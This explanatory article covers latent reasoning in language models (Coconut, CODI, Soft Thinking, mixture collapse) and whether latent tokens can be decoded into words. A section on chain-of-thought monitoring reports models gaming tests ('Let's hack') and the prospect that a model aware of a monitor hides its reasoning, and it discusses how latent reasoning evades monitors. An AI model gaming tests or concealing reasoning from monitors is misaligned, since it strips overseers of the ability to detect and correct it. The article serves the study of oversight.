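# Latent reasoning designs that stay decodable into tokens

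## Latent reasoning and what "decodable" can mean

In latent reasoning, a language model does its intermediate work in continuous vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Most chatbots that "think" before they answer do so in text, which a person can read. A model that reasons in vectors often needs fewer steps, but it leaves no text to read. Several research groups have therefore built designs that let readers recover words from the vectors. They call these designs decodable, interpretable or transparent, but they use these labels for quite different properties.

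### How a written chain of thought works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token the model stores a vector, the token's embedding, and the table of all these vectors is the embedding matrix. To predict the next token, the model looks up the embeddings of the text so far and passes them through a stack of layers. At the last position the top layer produces a new vector, the hidden state. A second table, the unembedding matrix, converts the hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With *h* for the hidden state at the current position and *W* for the unembedding matrix:

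probabilities of the next token = softmax(*W h*)

The software running the model then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw. It looks up that token's embedding, adds it to the end of the input, and repeats the cycle. A chain of thought (CoT) is the text this loop produces before the answer.

The loop adds computing power as well as text. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. A written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next pass can build on it.

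When a model picks a token, much of the information in its hidden state doesn't reach the next input. If the hidden state gives 50% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", and the model samples "30", the next input is the embedding of "30", exactly as if the model had been certain. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a written token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers at 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. Those are storage sizes, and a model may use only a small part of the larger figure. Later positions can still use what each layer computed at earlier ones, but that information moves only upwards through the layers, and only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer.

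### Coconut and CODI

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the best-known way around this bottleneck. In latent mode, Coconut skips the unembedding, the draw and the lookup, and feeds the last hidden state straight back as the next input vector. Each vector used this way is a latent token, which the paper calls a continuous thought. One special marker opens the latent stretch and another closes it, after which the model writes ordinary text again.

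A model cannot use such inputs without training, so Hao and colleagues replaced the written steps in stages. Training starts on ordinary written solutions. Stage one replaces the first written step with a fixed number of latent tokens, stage two replaces the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remains. For grade-school arithmetic, they used two latent tokens per step and ended with six. The training loss counts only errors in the text after the latent tokens, so it trains those tokens to help predict the later steps and the answer. Hao and colleagues stress that it does not train them to compress the words they replaced.

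The stages were essential. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, Coconut, built on the small model GPT-2, reached 34.1% accuracy. A version that skipped straight to the final stage of training reached 14.4%, slightly worse than a model that answered without reasoning (16.5%). A model that wrote out its reasoning reached 42.9%.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the same kind of model differently, by giving one network two tasks at once. As the teacher, the network reads a question and learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it reads the same question and produces six latent tokens, then the answer. The latent tokens are again hidden states fed back as inputs, but each first passes through a small extra two-layer network.

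What ties the two tasks together is a comparison at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". By then the teacher has read the whole written solution and the student has only its latent tokens. The training penalises the difference between the two at every layer:

distillation loss = average over layers of | *h*(teacher) − *h*(student) |

The penalty adjusts only the student's side, so the student moves towards the teacher. The total loss is a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary text-prediction losses of the two tasks. Shen and colleagues also cut the last reasoning step from the training solutions, because it states the result and the teacher could copy it to the colon. With GPT-2, the student solved 43.7% of GSM8k, close to the 44.1% of a model trained on written reasoning. Without the comparison at the colon, it solved 24.5%. With the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the gap to written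 reasoning was wider (55.6% against 61.6%).

Both systems are still the usual reference points. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies these two, and *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses Coconut as a baseline. Neither system's training objective specifies what a latent token should look like, so any words decoded from these vectors are a by-product. According to its makers, Coconut's latent tokens are not meant to be translated back into language. CODI's training target is at the colon, which comes after the latent tokens.

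### Vectors inside and outside the vocabulary

Whether a latent token has a natural reading in words depends partly on where it lies relative to the token embeddings. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) describe this geometry in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. Written reasoning can feed the model only token embeddings, which are a finite set of points, while latent reasoning can feed it any point in the space. Between these extremes are the weighted averages of token embeddings, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Each list of weights is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the set of all such distributions is the vocabulary simplex. Different distributions can give the same average. A latent token built as such an average is a soft token, and Soft Thinking is the standard method for building them.

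For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens whose two-dimensional embeddings are the corners of a square: "30" at (1, 1), "40" at (1, −1), "plus" at (−1, 1) and "so" at (−1, −1). The possible weighted averages of these embeddings are exactly the points in the square. A mixture of 60% "30", 30% "40" and 10% "plus" gives (0.8, 0.4), which is one of those points. No mixture gives (3, 1), because no embedding has a first coordinate above 1. Coconut's training doesn't prevent a latent token from landing at a point like (3, 1).

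A vector outside the square still has a reading of a sort. Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If the toy model uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, the two vectors give these results:

| Token | Embedding | Weight used to build (0.8, 0.4) | Projection of (0.8, 0.4) | Projection of (3, 1) |
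|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (1, 1) | 60% | 57% | 88% |
| 40 | (1, −1) | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| plus | (−1, 1) | 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| so | (−1, −1) | 0% | 5% | 0.03% |

The projection of (3, 1) looks sensible and is more sharply peaked than that of the vector inside the square, so a clean list of words doesn't show that the vector is close to any word. Projecting the mixture also doesn't recover its weights, because projection and averaging are not inverse operations. Different mixtures can even produce the same vector. A mixture of 70% "30", 20% "40" and 10% "so" gives (0.8, 0.4), just as the earlier mixture did with "plus" in place of "so". The same ambiguity can arise in real vocabularies, which have far more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions. A system that builds soft tokens can avoid it by logging the weights it uses.

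Projection can work surprisingly well on real latent tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows a Coconut model solving a problem about a girl who does three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. In the latent stretch, the top-scoring token was "30" at one position, "40" at a later one and "70" at the end. At positions in between, the top token was a formatting mark or an end-of-text marker, which had no obvious meaning.

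### Four requirements

It is tempting to look at "30", "40", "70" and conclude that the model's reasoning is open to view. That conclusion bundles together several claims, which need different evidence. "Decodable" can name any of these four requirements:

- Writable: some procedure turns the vector into tokens.
- Recoverable: the tokens reproduce, better than chance, the span of reasoning that the vector stands for. A span is the run of written reasoning tokens that one latent token replaces.
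- Causally used: changing the decoded content in the latent tokens changes the answer accordingly.
- Monitorable: a monitor, meaning a person, model or classifier that inspects the reasoning or the activations, can detect a behaviour of interest from it.

Writability is very easy to achieve, because vocabulary projection gives a ranked list of tokens for any vector of the right length, even a random one. Testing recoverability requires something to compare the text with, usually a gold trace (a known correct written solution). It also requires a fair estimate of how well the text would match by chance. A decoder that has seen the question may work out "30" and "40" by itself, in which case its text reflects the decoder's own work rather than the content of the vector.

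Showing causal use requires an experiment on the model. For example, a system might be asked, "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens; how many are left?" It reasons in three soft tokens, each with weights over the vocabulary, and then answers 10. The highest-weighted tokens are "12", "−2" and "10", so the latent tokens are writable by construction and also match the correct solution. An experimenter then replaces the first soft token with one that stands for "15". If the model were computing from that token, the answer should become 13. If the answer stays at 10 after the swap, and also after the experimenter deletes all three soft tokens, the model must have worked it out while reading the question. The soft tokens then described the calculation without contributing to the answer. The swap alone wouldn't show this, because the model might still have found the "12" in one of the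 other vectors.

Something close to this happens in real systems. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent tokens from fine-tuned Coconut models, accuracy on a logic task fell by at most one percentage point.

Monitorability differs somewhat from the other three. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. By that definition, a monitor might not need text. A classifier on the raw vectors could in principle flag deception even if nobody could translate them. It is at least as likely that the vectors can be translated but the text leaves out what a monitor needs. For example, "30, 40, 70" may be an accurate and causally used record of a calculation and still not show why the model is doing it.

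Work on written reasoning already draws similar distinctions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately scores legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text contains what the reader needs). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three places where monitoring can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. Latent reasoning adds a translation step before all three that can lose or invent information.

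### Why developers want both properties

The main argument for latent reasoning is that it could reduce computation and time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that many current reasoning models write thousands of tokens per query. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token requires a full pass through the network and a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and that the passes must run one after another. A large share of these tokens serves only grammar and flow. In a small-scale test using GPT-2 on one graphics processor, written reasoning took 0.17 seconds per problem in bare equations and 0.36 seconds in full sentences. CODI took 0.062 seconds in both comparisons because it always uses six latent tokens and two markers. Researchers also hope that a vector can hold several candidate steps at once, whereas a written token can express only one.

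The case for keeping reasoning in words is about safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, is the standard statement of it. The paper proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. In the cases it cites, when models gamed a test or followed a malicious instruction, their reasoning often made this explicit, with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

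They give two reasons to expect such text to be informative. The first, which they regard as useful but fragile, is propensity, the tendency of models to reason aloud even when they could manage without it. Training could remove the habit, and a model that knows about the monitor might suppress it. The second is necessity. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written tokens, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text at some point. If the most dangerous acts need long planning, part of that planning has to appear where a monitor can see it.

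Korbak and colleagues caution that the argument shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text, so the incriminating part could be elsewhere. Models might also come to use words in private senses, though training on human language works against that. Some harmful acts may require little reasoning.

Latent reasoning removes the architecture's need to put a long chain of steps into words. In Coconut, the hidden state travels from the top layer to the bottom as a vector instead. Korbak and colleagues identify this kind of design as a threat to monitoring. They also ask whether hybrid approaches could preserve partial visibility while still using latent computation, which is roughly what the decodable designs attempt. They recommend that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release. They suggest that a company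 that goes ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor might document that decision in the model's system card, the safety report published with it.

Written reasoning has safety value because the later computation depends on the text. A decoder that prints plausible words alongside a latent computation produces something that looks like a chain of thought but lacks this dependence. The necessity argument therefore implies that decoding restores the safety value only if the decoded content is causally used in the later computation and a monitor can use it too.

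The question has become more pressing since 2025. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without any written chain of thought, and it predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they scale. The UK institute reached a similar view through its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Outside the research literature, Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a related way of doing more computation between words. Some evidence points the other way. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training directly for monitorability improves it, although the method applies to written reasoning and the paper leaves open how well the gains survive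 further training.

### Four families of design

Designs that try to keep latent reasoning decodable differ mainly in what they constrain. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Reasoning Beyond Language* and sort methods by where the latent vector comes from and how directly training supervises it. Yu and colleagues add a class that interleaves latent and written steps. A builder has four main choices, which can be combined in one system.

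| Design family | What it constrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of vocabulary embeddings | The input vector, which must be a weighted average of token embeddings | Whether the model makes use of anything beyond the heaviest token |
| Latent tokens trained to match written steps | The training target, which comes from the text that the vector replaces | Whether a vector close to its target also reads as that text |
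| Attached decoders | A decoder, which must write out the step from the latent token | Whether the words come from the vector or from the decoder's own guesswork |
| Latent stretches interleaved with text | The share of the reasoning that stays written | What happens between the written parts |

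## Building latent tokens as mixtures of vocabulary embeddings

The most direct way to keep latent reasoning close to words is to make each latent token a soft token, a weighted average of token embeddings. A system that logs the weights can show every step as a mix of tokens without a separate decoder. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard method, which needs no training and works on existing models such as QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

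### One step of Soft Thinking

Soft Thinking changes only the reasoning phase. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model and takes the probabilities of the next token, as in ordinary decoding.
2. It discards unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Zhang and colleagues set k to 30 and p to 0.95, and found that a further cap of 15 tokens worked best for QwQ-32B and 10 for two DeepSeek models.
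3. It renormalises, dividing each remaining probability by their sum so that the weights add up to one again.
4. It multiplies each remaining token's embedding by its weight and adds up the results.
5. It feeds the sum to the model as the next input.

With *w*(k) for the renormalised weight of token k and *e*(k) for its embedding:

next input = sum over k of *w*(k) *e*(k)

Suppose that at one step, with the four-token toy vocabulary from the previous section, the model gives "30" a probability of 57%, "40" 28.5%, "plus" 9.5% and "so" 5%. The three highest probabilities add up to exactly 95%, so top-p truncation drops "so".

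| Token | Embedding | Probability | Weight after renormalising | Weight × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (1, 1) | 57% | 60% | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 40 | (1, −1) | 28.5% | 30% | (0.3, −0.3) |
| plus | (−1, 1) | 9.5% | 10% | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| so | (−1, −1) | 5% | 0% | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | 100% | 100% | (0.8, 0.4) |

The next input is (0.8, 0.4). Ordinary decoding would have picked one token, most likely "30", and fed in (1, 1).

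The reasoning phase ends when the most probable token is the marker that closes the model's thinking. From then on the software picks one token at a time, so the answer is normal text. Zhang and colleagues added a second stopping rule, Cold Stop, because the model has never met averaged embeddings in training and long runs of them can send it into endless repetition. Cold Stop tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution:

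*H* = − sum over k of *p*(k) log *p*(k)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The toy distribution has an entropy of about 1.05 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. If the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps in a row, the software inserts the closing marker itself. The experiments used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2 nats and 128 to 1,024 steps. SwiReasoning, a later hybrid, uses entropy to switch between soft tokens and text.

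Coconut skips the probabilities and feeds the hidden state directly back into the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that this suits small models, which typically use one table for both embedding and unembedding. Models above about 7 billion parameters typically have two separate tables, so a hidden state is the wrong kind of input for the bottom layer. When the researchers fed QwQ-32B its raw hidden states without any retraining, it solved none of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and every attempt ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. A plain average of the five leading embeddings solved 7%, while Soft Thinking solved 83%. Both averages lie inside the vocabulary's region, so lying there doesn't guarantee good results. A mixture seems to work mainly when it is weighted heavily towards one token.

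A soft token requires the same full pass through the network as a written one, so any saving in compute comes from shorter reasoning chains. Zhang and colleagues report using up to 22% fewer tokens.

### What a reader sees

The output of a Soft Thinking run is a ranked list of tokens for each step. For a model multiplying 43 by 34, part of such a log could look like this (the figures are invented):

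| Step | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiply (71%) | start (18%) | break (11%) |
| 2 | 43 (99%) | by (1%) | |
| 3 | by (98%) | and (2%) | |
| 4 | 4 (64%) | 30 (36%) | |

Reading down the first column gives "multiply 43 by 4". Zhang and colleagues print their traces this way and call them highly readable. In their own run on 43 × 34, the first column is a fluent solution of 96 tokens, against 157 for ordinary reasoning. The full lists show that the weights were fairly even where the model was choosing how to phrase or order the work, and almost all on one token during exact calculation. At steps 36 and 37 the weight was split between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30, with more on 4, and at step 42 the trace continued with 4.

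Zhang and colleagues take such splits as a sign that the model explores several lines of reasoning at once. Their mathematical argument starts from the exact probability of an answer, which is a sum over every possible chain of thought. For the first reasoning token *t*:

*P*(answer) = sum over *t* of *P*(*t*) × *P*(answer given *t*)

Soft Thinking replaces this average of many outcomes with one outcome for the averaged input:

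*P*(answer) ≈ *P*(answer given the average of all *t*, weighted by *P*(*t*))

Using a blended embedding at each step replaces an enormous sum over possible reasoning chains with a single chain. Suppose "4" has probability 64% and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while "30" has probability 36% and leads there 70% of the time. The exact total is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.828. A single pass on the blended input is guaranteed to give 0.828 only if the model's output changes linearly as the input moves from "4" to "30". Transformers aren't linear, so whether the single pass gives the same result has to be tested.

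### Mixture collapse

The experiments mostly show that it doesn't hold. The main objection to Soft Thinking is mixture collapse, in which the model processes a soft token as if it contained only its most probable token.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At steps where the model produced a soft token, they ran it on the whole mixture, on the top token alone and on the second token alone. They compared the next-token predictions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when two distributions share no tokens. The mixture's prediction nearly always matched the top token's, with a divergence close to zero. Its divergence from the second token's prediction was often close to the maximum.

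A mixture that is 99% one token would give this result even in a model that handled mixtures perfectly. So Wu and colleagues also chose steps where the two leading tokens pointed in clearly different directions and set the tokens' weights by hand to 60% and 40%. They used vocabulary projection to check how many of the words associated with each token appeared in the hidden state at each layer. Both sets of words became more prominent over the first two or three layers. After that, the top token's words dominated completely and the second token's words faded.

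Over a whole chain, this pushes Soft Thinking towards greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because each step's top token shapes the next prediction. Wu and colleagues joined the top tokens from Soft Thinking runs and found that the resulting text was much closer to greedy output than ordinary sampled reasoning was. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which may explain why Soft Thinking had lower average accuracy than ordinary sampling in all three models they tested.

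Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a similar comparison on QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B. Every 50 steps, they replaced one soft token with the plain embedding of its top token, left the earlier soft tokens in place, and compared the hidden states. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, averaged 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B.

On average, the soft tokens were only slightly mixed to begin with. The entropy of their weights averaged 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in Qwen2-1.5B, equivalent to two-token splits of about 96% to 4% and 98% to 2%. The entropy varied widely, so most steps were practically a single token and a few were broad mixtures. At the broad steps, the alternatives tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", rather than different ideas about the problem.

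The similarity is therefore high both because most soft tokens contain almost nothing beyond the top token and because the model largely discards the rest. To study the discarding on its own, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from throughout its training. In the finished model, the entropy of the projected prediction fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were mixed. The same network with random weights kept a high entropy in every layer. The fall developed gradually over training, which points to next-token training as the cause. But a confident final prediction doesn't show which token in the mixture produced it, so the hand-set mixtures of Wu and colleagues are more direct evidence that the top token dominates.

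### Whether training can prevent collapse

A model might learn to hold several candidates in one vector if it were trained on latent tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this with Coconut, whose latent tokens are hidden states rather than vocabulary mixtures. They used ProsQA, logic puzzles that Coconut's makers designed to reward exploring several paths at once. In one example with made-up words, Rex is a dax, all daxes are wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. The model has to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple.

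| Model | Accuracy with latent tokens | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, trained from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
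| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The models fine-tuned from ordinary pretrained language models barely needed their latent tokens. Projecting GPT-2's latent tokens into words showed that the final answer ("blicket" in the example) already dominated before any latent reasoning and stayed dominant. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the next link in the chain ("wug") led at first, and the final answer took over only at the last step. The fine-tuned Coconut model apparently worked out the answer while reading the puzzle and then copied it through the latent tokens.

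In models trained from scratch on latent reasoning, by contrast, the latent tokens put most of their weight on the correct next link and a substantial share on the other possible links, as expected from superposition. Removing the latent tokens sharply reduced accuracy. The 13.8% figure may overstate the effect somewhat. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained two-layer models of the same width three times, accuracy averaged 30.9% without latent tokens and 96.0% with them.

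These results show that a transformer can learn superposition, but the conditions were very special. The models trained from scratch had a vocabulary of 40 symbols, solved a simplified version of the puzzles and followed a different training schedule from the fine-tuned ones. Width also mattered, since at a fixed size of about 15 million parameters, a shallow, wide model depended on its latent tokens, while a narrow, 12-layer one scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. Learning to write out the reasoning first did not prevent superposition in these small models, so training on ordinary text can't fully explain why large models lack it.

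### How a mixture collapses over successive steps

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, separates several causes of collapse. One test gives the model a blend of three words with obvious colours, such as 50% "blood", 25% "grass" and 25% "sky", and asks for the colour. A model that followed these proportions would answer red half the time, and green and blue a quarter of the time each. Instead, the colour of the most heavily weighted word had a probability of 99.5%, averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question.

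Some of this distortion comes from the transformer's design and some from training. Backour built 1,000 two-word test items (is lava/fridge hot or cold?) and measured how well the hidden state preserved the mixture's proportions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is an abrupt switch at 50%. At the final layer, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the same architecture with random weights. Larger models preserved mixtures less well, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring 0.13, compared with 0.61 for its random-weight version.

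Even a model that preserved mixtures perfectly through its layers would lose them over several steps. Suppose a soft token has weight *w* on token A and 1 − *w* on token B, and the model's output scores are the same weighted average of the scores it would give after A alone and after B alone. Softmax turns these averaged scores into probabilities that aren't the weighted average of the two separate distributions for A and B, and those distorted probabilities become the weights of the next soft token.

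To follow the loop with just two tokens, let *D*(A) be the log-odds of A over B at the next step when the current input is pure A, and *D*(B) the same log-odds when it is pure B. Write the balance of the mixture as *u* = 2*w* − 1, which is 1 for pure A, 0 for an even mixture and −1 for pure B. Then

*L* = (*D*(A) − *D*(B)) / 2

*b* = (*D*(A) + *D*(B)) / 2

next *u* = tanh((*b* + *L u*) / 2)

The coupling *L* measures how far the predictions after A and after B differ, and *b* measures any lean that they share. When *b* is zero and the mixture is nearly even, each step multiplies the imbalance by roughly *L*/2. A coupling of 2 is therefore the tipping point. Starting from 60% A and 40% B with *b* = 0, the share of A develops like this:

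| Step | Coupling of 4 | Coupling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 93% | 51% |
| 4 | 97% | 51% |

Neither a coupling of 4 nor a coupling of 1 preserves the mixture. At 4, the small majority grows until the mixture is nearly pure A. At 1, it fades to an even split. A mixture that started at 40% A would end up at the same split, so the proportions no longer carry any information.

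In the symmetric case, a coupling of 2 means each token makes its own continuation about seven times as probable as the other's. Confident language models easily exceed that. In 50-step runs of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, Backour found couplings mostly above 2 and a much smaller shared lean. These runs mixed the output scores directly instead of feeding in soft tokens, which isolates the effect of softmax from the effects of the layers.

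Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities before they go back in, which lowers the coupling. In Backour's test, this only replaced amplification with fading, and the change was close to the predicted value of 2. No single temperature can hold a mixture steady, because the coupling changes with the context at each step. Backour also proves that preserving a mixture of K tokens can require a correction with at least K − 1 separate context-dependent quantities, provided that changes in the context can push the mixture in every direction independently. Backour did not measure whether this condition holds.

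### Adding Gumbel noise

Wu and colleagues responded to the greedy loop by adding randomness to the weights. Their method draws a random number *g*(k) for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, divides by a temperature τ and applies softmax:

*w*(k) = softmax((log *p*(k) + *g*(k)) / τ)

Suppose the toy weights are 60% "30", 30% "40" and 10% "plus", and the random draws are 0.2, 1.3 and −0.4. With τ = 0.5, the value that Wu and colleagues used, the new weights are about 31%, 69% and 0.3%, so "40" leads. With τ = 0.1 and the same draws, the weight of "40" rises to about 98%.

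With Gumbel noise, each token ranks first with exactly its original probability, so "40" leads in 30% of draws in the example. The top tokens in the log are therefore chosen as in ordinary sampling, and the mixture adds small amounts of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues also tried drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, but its draws tended to be close to either a single token or the original weights. Only the Gumbel version beat ordinary sampling on average in all three models, and the gain was about one point or less.

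The noise gets the model out of the greedy loop without changing how it processes a mixture. A system that uses this noise has to log the noisy weights, because those are what the model received. The original probabilities would rank "30" first at a step where the input was mostly "40".

### Giving a mixture a probability

Randomness also makes it possible to train soft tokens with reinforcement learning, the method behind most current reasoning models. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the answers, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. For each attempt, with *A* for how much better its reward was than that of the other attempts, the quantity to increase is

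*A* × (log *P*(reasoning) + log *P*(answer given reasoning))

Plain Soft Thinking cannot use the first term, because its soft tokens follow from the prompt without any random choice. Every attempt at a prompt contains the same reasoning, so there is no *P*(reasoning) to raise or lower. Training could in principle propagate the error back through the whole chain of soft tokens, but this takes a lot of memory. Three groups instead made the soft tokens random, each in a different way.

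Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, draw K ordinary tokens at every step and merge their embeddings. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up:

log *P*(reasoning) = sum over all steps and all K draws of log *P*(drawn token)

With K = 3 and the toy weights, the draws might be "30", "30" and "40". Their joint probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108, and a plain average gives a soft token of two thirds "30" and one third "40". If the attempt earns a high reward, the update raises the probability of both tokens. When the model is confident, all three draws are usually the same, so the soft token is an ordinary token. Extra draws add little computation because they all come from the same pass through the network. Reasoning ends as soon as one of the draws is the closing marker.

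Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, keep the full mixture and add Gaussian noise to the vector itself. If *h* is the clean mixture, *h′* the noisy version and σ the size of the noise, then

log *P*(*h′*) = −|*h′* − *h*|² / (2σ²) + constant

After a good attempt, the update moves the clean mixture towards the noisy vector that led to the reward. This takes little enough compute to allow chains of hundreds of soft tokens, compared with six in Coconut.

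However, the noise makes the log less reliable. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that different mixtures can give the same vector, so the training signal can't be traced to a particular token's probability. They also show that a vector with Gaussian noise almost never matches any mixture of a few tokens. A log of the clean weights then describes a point near the model's input rather than the input itself.

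SofT-GRPO uses Gumbel noise instead. During an attempt, the software stores each token's noisy score, *s*(k) = log *p*(k) + *g*(k), and treats these scores as the model's choice. After an update has changed the probabilities, it works out how likely the same scores would now be:

log *P*(scores) = sum over k of [−(*s*(k) − log *p*(k)) − exp(−(*s*(k) − log *p*(k)))]

In the earlier example, a high noise draw of 1.3 put "40" in first place. If an update raises the probability of "40" from 30% to 40% and lowers that of "30" from 60% to 50%, the stored scores become about 16% more likely. A high reward therefore pushes the model towards that change, and one step can adjust the probabilities of several tokens at once. The input is still an exact mixture of vocabulary embeddings, so a log of the noisy weights records it completely.

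Zheng and colleagues had to keep their mixtures very narrow, with at most five tokens and a Gumbel temperature of 0.1. Training collapsed when they either raised the temperature to 0.25 or turned off top-p truncation. They attribute the collapse to soft tokens drifting away from the embeddings the model had learned to process.

### Training with mixtures and deploying with text

Butt and colleagues varied how a model reasons during training independently of how it reasons when run afterwards. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using ordinary tokens, soft tokens, or "fuzzy" tokens, which are nearly single embeddings with the same Gaussian noise as soft tokens. They then ran each trained model with all three kinds, with and without randomness.

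Ordinary tokens generally worked best at run time, however the model was trained. The best combination was training with soft or fuzzy tokens and running with ordinary ones. It matched ordinary training when the model had one attempt at each problem and solved more problems when it had 32. Using soft tokens at run time did not help models trained on ordinary text. Fuzzy training did about as well as soft training, even though fuzzy tokens contain almost no mixture, so the gain probably comes more from the noise than from mixing tokens.

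Zheng and colleagues report a more favourable result for soft tokens at run time. Their models, which used soft tokens both in training and at run time, scored 0.13 points higher on a single attempt than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that blending tokens helps a finished model to reason, because the gap is so small and the mixtures were so narrow.

Other work also uses mixtures mainly as a training aid. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) mixes a small set of likely tokens during reinforcement learning to make the model's attempts more varied, then decodes normally. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) applies the idea to supervised training on written solutions. At nearly every position, it blends the correct token's embedding with a soft token computed from the model's own prediction. The trained model writes ordinary text.

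This is the easiest option to defend for a builder who cares about oversight, because the deployed model has a normal chain of thought with no latent tokens to decode. Later steps depend on the written ones just as they do in any other reasoning model. But this option loses any savings in computation that reasoning in vectors might have brought.

### Narrow and broad mixtures

Soft tokens that stay soft at run time are easy to read when most of their weight is on one vocabulary token. If that token has 98% of the weight, the sequence of top tokens is practically a written chain of thought. This collapse toward one token makes the sequence a better guide to the reasoning, because later computation depends mainly on the token the reader sees. But such a chain also does little that written text couldn't do. The remaining 2% can still affect the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found steps where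 the mixture led to a different continuation from its top token, and over a long chain these steps gradually pulled the reasoning away from the greedy path. Someone reading only the top tokens would not see why.

A broad mixture could in principle hold more information than a written token, but it is much harder to read. A list such as "4 (50%), 30 (50%)" may mean that the model will multiply by one of these numbers, by both in turn, or by either because the order doesn't matter. The list has no "or", "and" or "then" to show which. In a Multiplex Thinking trace about cars choosing lanes, the merged alternatives include near-synonyms such as "occupied" and "used". Zheng and colleagues saw mixtures with high weights on both "Yeah" and "No" after training a model with SofT-GRPO, which they interpret as the model keeping several branches open. They did not test whether the later reasoning followed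 both branches, and the pair alone doesn't show what the "Yeah" or "No" was about.

The weights accurately record what went into the model, but they can also mislead readers about which words affected the answer. In Backour's colour test, a log would show 50% "blood", 25% "grass" and 25% "sky", even though "grass" and "sky" had almost no effect on the answer.

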